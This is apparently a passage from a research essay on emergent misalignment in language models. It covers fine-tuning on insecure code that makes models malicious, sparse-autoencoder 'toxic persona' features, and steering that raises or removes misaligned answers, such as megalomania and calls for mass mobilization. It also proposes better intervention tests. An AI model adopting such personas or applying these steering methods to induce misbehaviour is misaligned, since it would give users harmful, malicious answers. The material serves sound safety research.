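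Lee and colleagues discuss the main alternatives to their account. They accept that the models match patterns in their training text and consider this compatible with it, which seems right. They object that personas are too loosely defined to test, which was a fair criticism of much earlier work but does not apply to a persona with a measurable direction. They also argue that if models merely tended to stay semantically coherent, a model with a single active symptom would be more resistant, because its text is more uniform. This is less convincing, because someone who expresses guilt, pessimism and low self-esteem is no less coherent than someone who expresses guilt alone, and makes the model more likely to continue in a depressed character. Larger models are probably also better at recognizing such a character, which would explain why the effect grows with size.

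The experiments therefore give good evidence of self-sustaining loops in models that repeatedly process their own answers, but they do not show whether the loops consist of twelve interacting features or one persona. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cleanly rule out every alternative, and stress that their results do not imply that models suffer.

### Personas as a common cause

Other researchers have found directions that behave like personas. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure also made the model give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. This resembles a positive manifold of bad behaviour, because training one kind increases many others.

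Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, attribute emergent misalignment to a common cause. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activity of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. One of these responded most to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activity produced malicious answers, and subtracting it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. The change in this feature's activity also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

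In their account, the model learns many personas from its original training text. A malicious or careless persona makes bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that persona. Since the persona is also associated with other behaviour, the model gets worse in many areas. Fine-tuning on good advice reverses the process. After about 140 examples of correct health advice, a model that had learned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.5 percent of the time.

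Nadaf (2026) tested this idea on a 14-billion-parameter model in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model process identical responses twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. The differences in activity gave four directions for each of four domains, including code and sports. These sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would.

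Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. This reduced the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the persona directions to the original model raised the rate from zero to as much as 45.4 percent.

This result is weaker evidence for a common cause than it appears, because the model with the directions removed also failed to learn to give the bad advice. Its score for giving such advice in the trained domain fell from .90 to zero, so the experiment cannot show how the behaviour would have spread. Nadaf acknowledges this problem, and also that the random directions may have carried much less of the model's activity than the persona directions. When he removed the persona directions only after fine-tuning, while the model generated its answers,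 misalignment fell by 36 percent. If those directions fully captured a single cause, misalignment should have disappeared. The remainder could come from other causes or from incomplete removal.

A single persona also does not fit the details of the GPT-4o results. Wang and colleagues identified ten entries with strong effects on misalignment, several related to sarcasm and satire. The toxic persona increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas an entry for satire could produce factual errors. Different training data led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, and none matched the effect of any single entry.

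Vetter and colleagues found similar variety in four open models. They selected roughly 30 candidate features per model, and steering about 20 percent of them could induce misalignment. The strongest raised the misalignment rate to 62 percent, compared with at most 35 percent after harmful fine-tuning. In one model, steering three different features produced three kinds of answer to the same prompt: megalomania, rigid views about gender, and calls for mass mobilization. Features chosen at random from the same pool had almost no effect. The features that changed most during fine-tuning were not the most effective to steer, much as central symptoms need not be the best ones to treat.

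These findings suggest several group factors, possibly with a more general one above them. They are also compatible with interaction between separate traits, because traits that supported one another would also spread bad behaviour.

### Why steering a direction does not settle the question

To steer a model, researchers replace its activity *x* with x + αw, where *w* is the feature's direction and α is the strength. If *w* is the joint entry for A and B, adding 2 units of it raises both components by 1.41. This changes both the behaviour that depends on A and the behaviour that depends on B. The same would happen whether A and B had a common cause, supported each other, or merely tended to occur in the same texts.

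Suppose a toxic persona direction is the sum of directions for contempt for the user, disregard for the law and a taste for violence. Steering along it would increase all three and make the model act like a convincing villain. The experiment shows that the direction has broad effects, but not that a single variable in the network controls them. Steering is a fat-handed intervention, like a therapy that changes sleep, worry and hope together.

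Subtracting a direction has the same problem, and its effects can depend on the method. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that preventing fine-tuning from changing a model along a persona direction reduced misalignment. But Nadaf reports that pushing the model's activity away from that direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent, probably because training compensated for the push. Both results come from one family of models, and partly from single training runs.

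### Changing one component at a time

A better experiment would change one component and measure whether the others change in response. To find a direction for each suspected component, researchers would first need texts in which the components occur separately, such as texts that show contempt without lawbreaking or the reverse. They would then steer along only the part of one direction that is perpendicular to the others. This would leave the measurements of the other components unchanged at the steered layer, so any later change in them would have to come from the network's own computation.

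Researchers could raise one component and check whether the change spreads to later layers, tokens and answers. If the components only share an earlier cause, raising one should not change the others. If they support one another, the others should rise, although perhaps by much less than their correlations suggest, as in the mutualism simulation. Most trials with people cannot detect effects this small, but researchers can run the same model on many thousands of prompts with and without the change. Wang and colleagues, Vetter and colleagues and Nadaf mostly measured how steering changed the models' answers, not how it changed other features.

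If the others do follow, the influence might still pass through a persona. Researchers could check this without steering by using Lee and colleagues' task. They could replace one of the 29 answers in the prompt with a gloomier one, record the change in the new answers, and repeat this for each of the other 28. If one persona carries the influence, small changes should show Spearman's proportional pattern. For example, if a gloomier answer about guilt shifts the answers about energy and self-esteem in a ratio of 2 to 1, a gloomier answer about risk should shift them in the same ratio. If guilt has its own link to self-esteem, the ratios should differ.

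The same check would work for training. Nadaf found that training on bad financial advice increased the model's preference for misaligned answers to medical questions by 51 nats, a logarithmic unit of probability, while training on bad medical advice increased it for financial questions by only 11. A single persona could explain this difference if financial training shifted it more than medical training did. Two domains don't provide any ratios to compare, but four would be enough.

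Unequal ratios would rule out a single persona. If the ratios were equal, the components could still be linked directly, because links of equal strength produce the same pattern. To test for direct links, researchers would have to hold the persona at its normal level while changing one component. If the other components still responded, they would have links that bypass the persona. Researchers would first have to subtract the components' directions from the persona's, so that holding the persona did not also hold the components. If nothing remained after the subtraction, the persona in that layer would be no more than the sum of its components, and any separate cause would have to lie earlier in the network.
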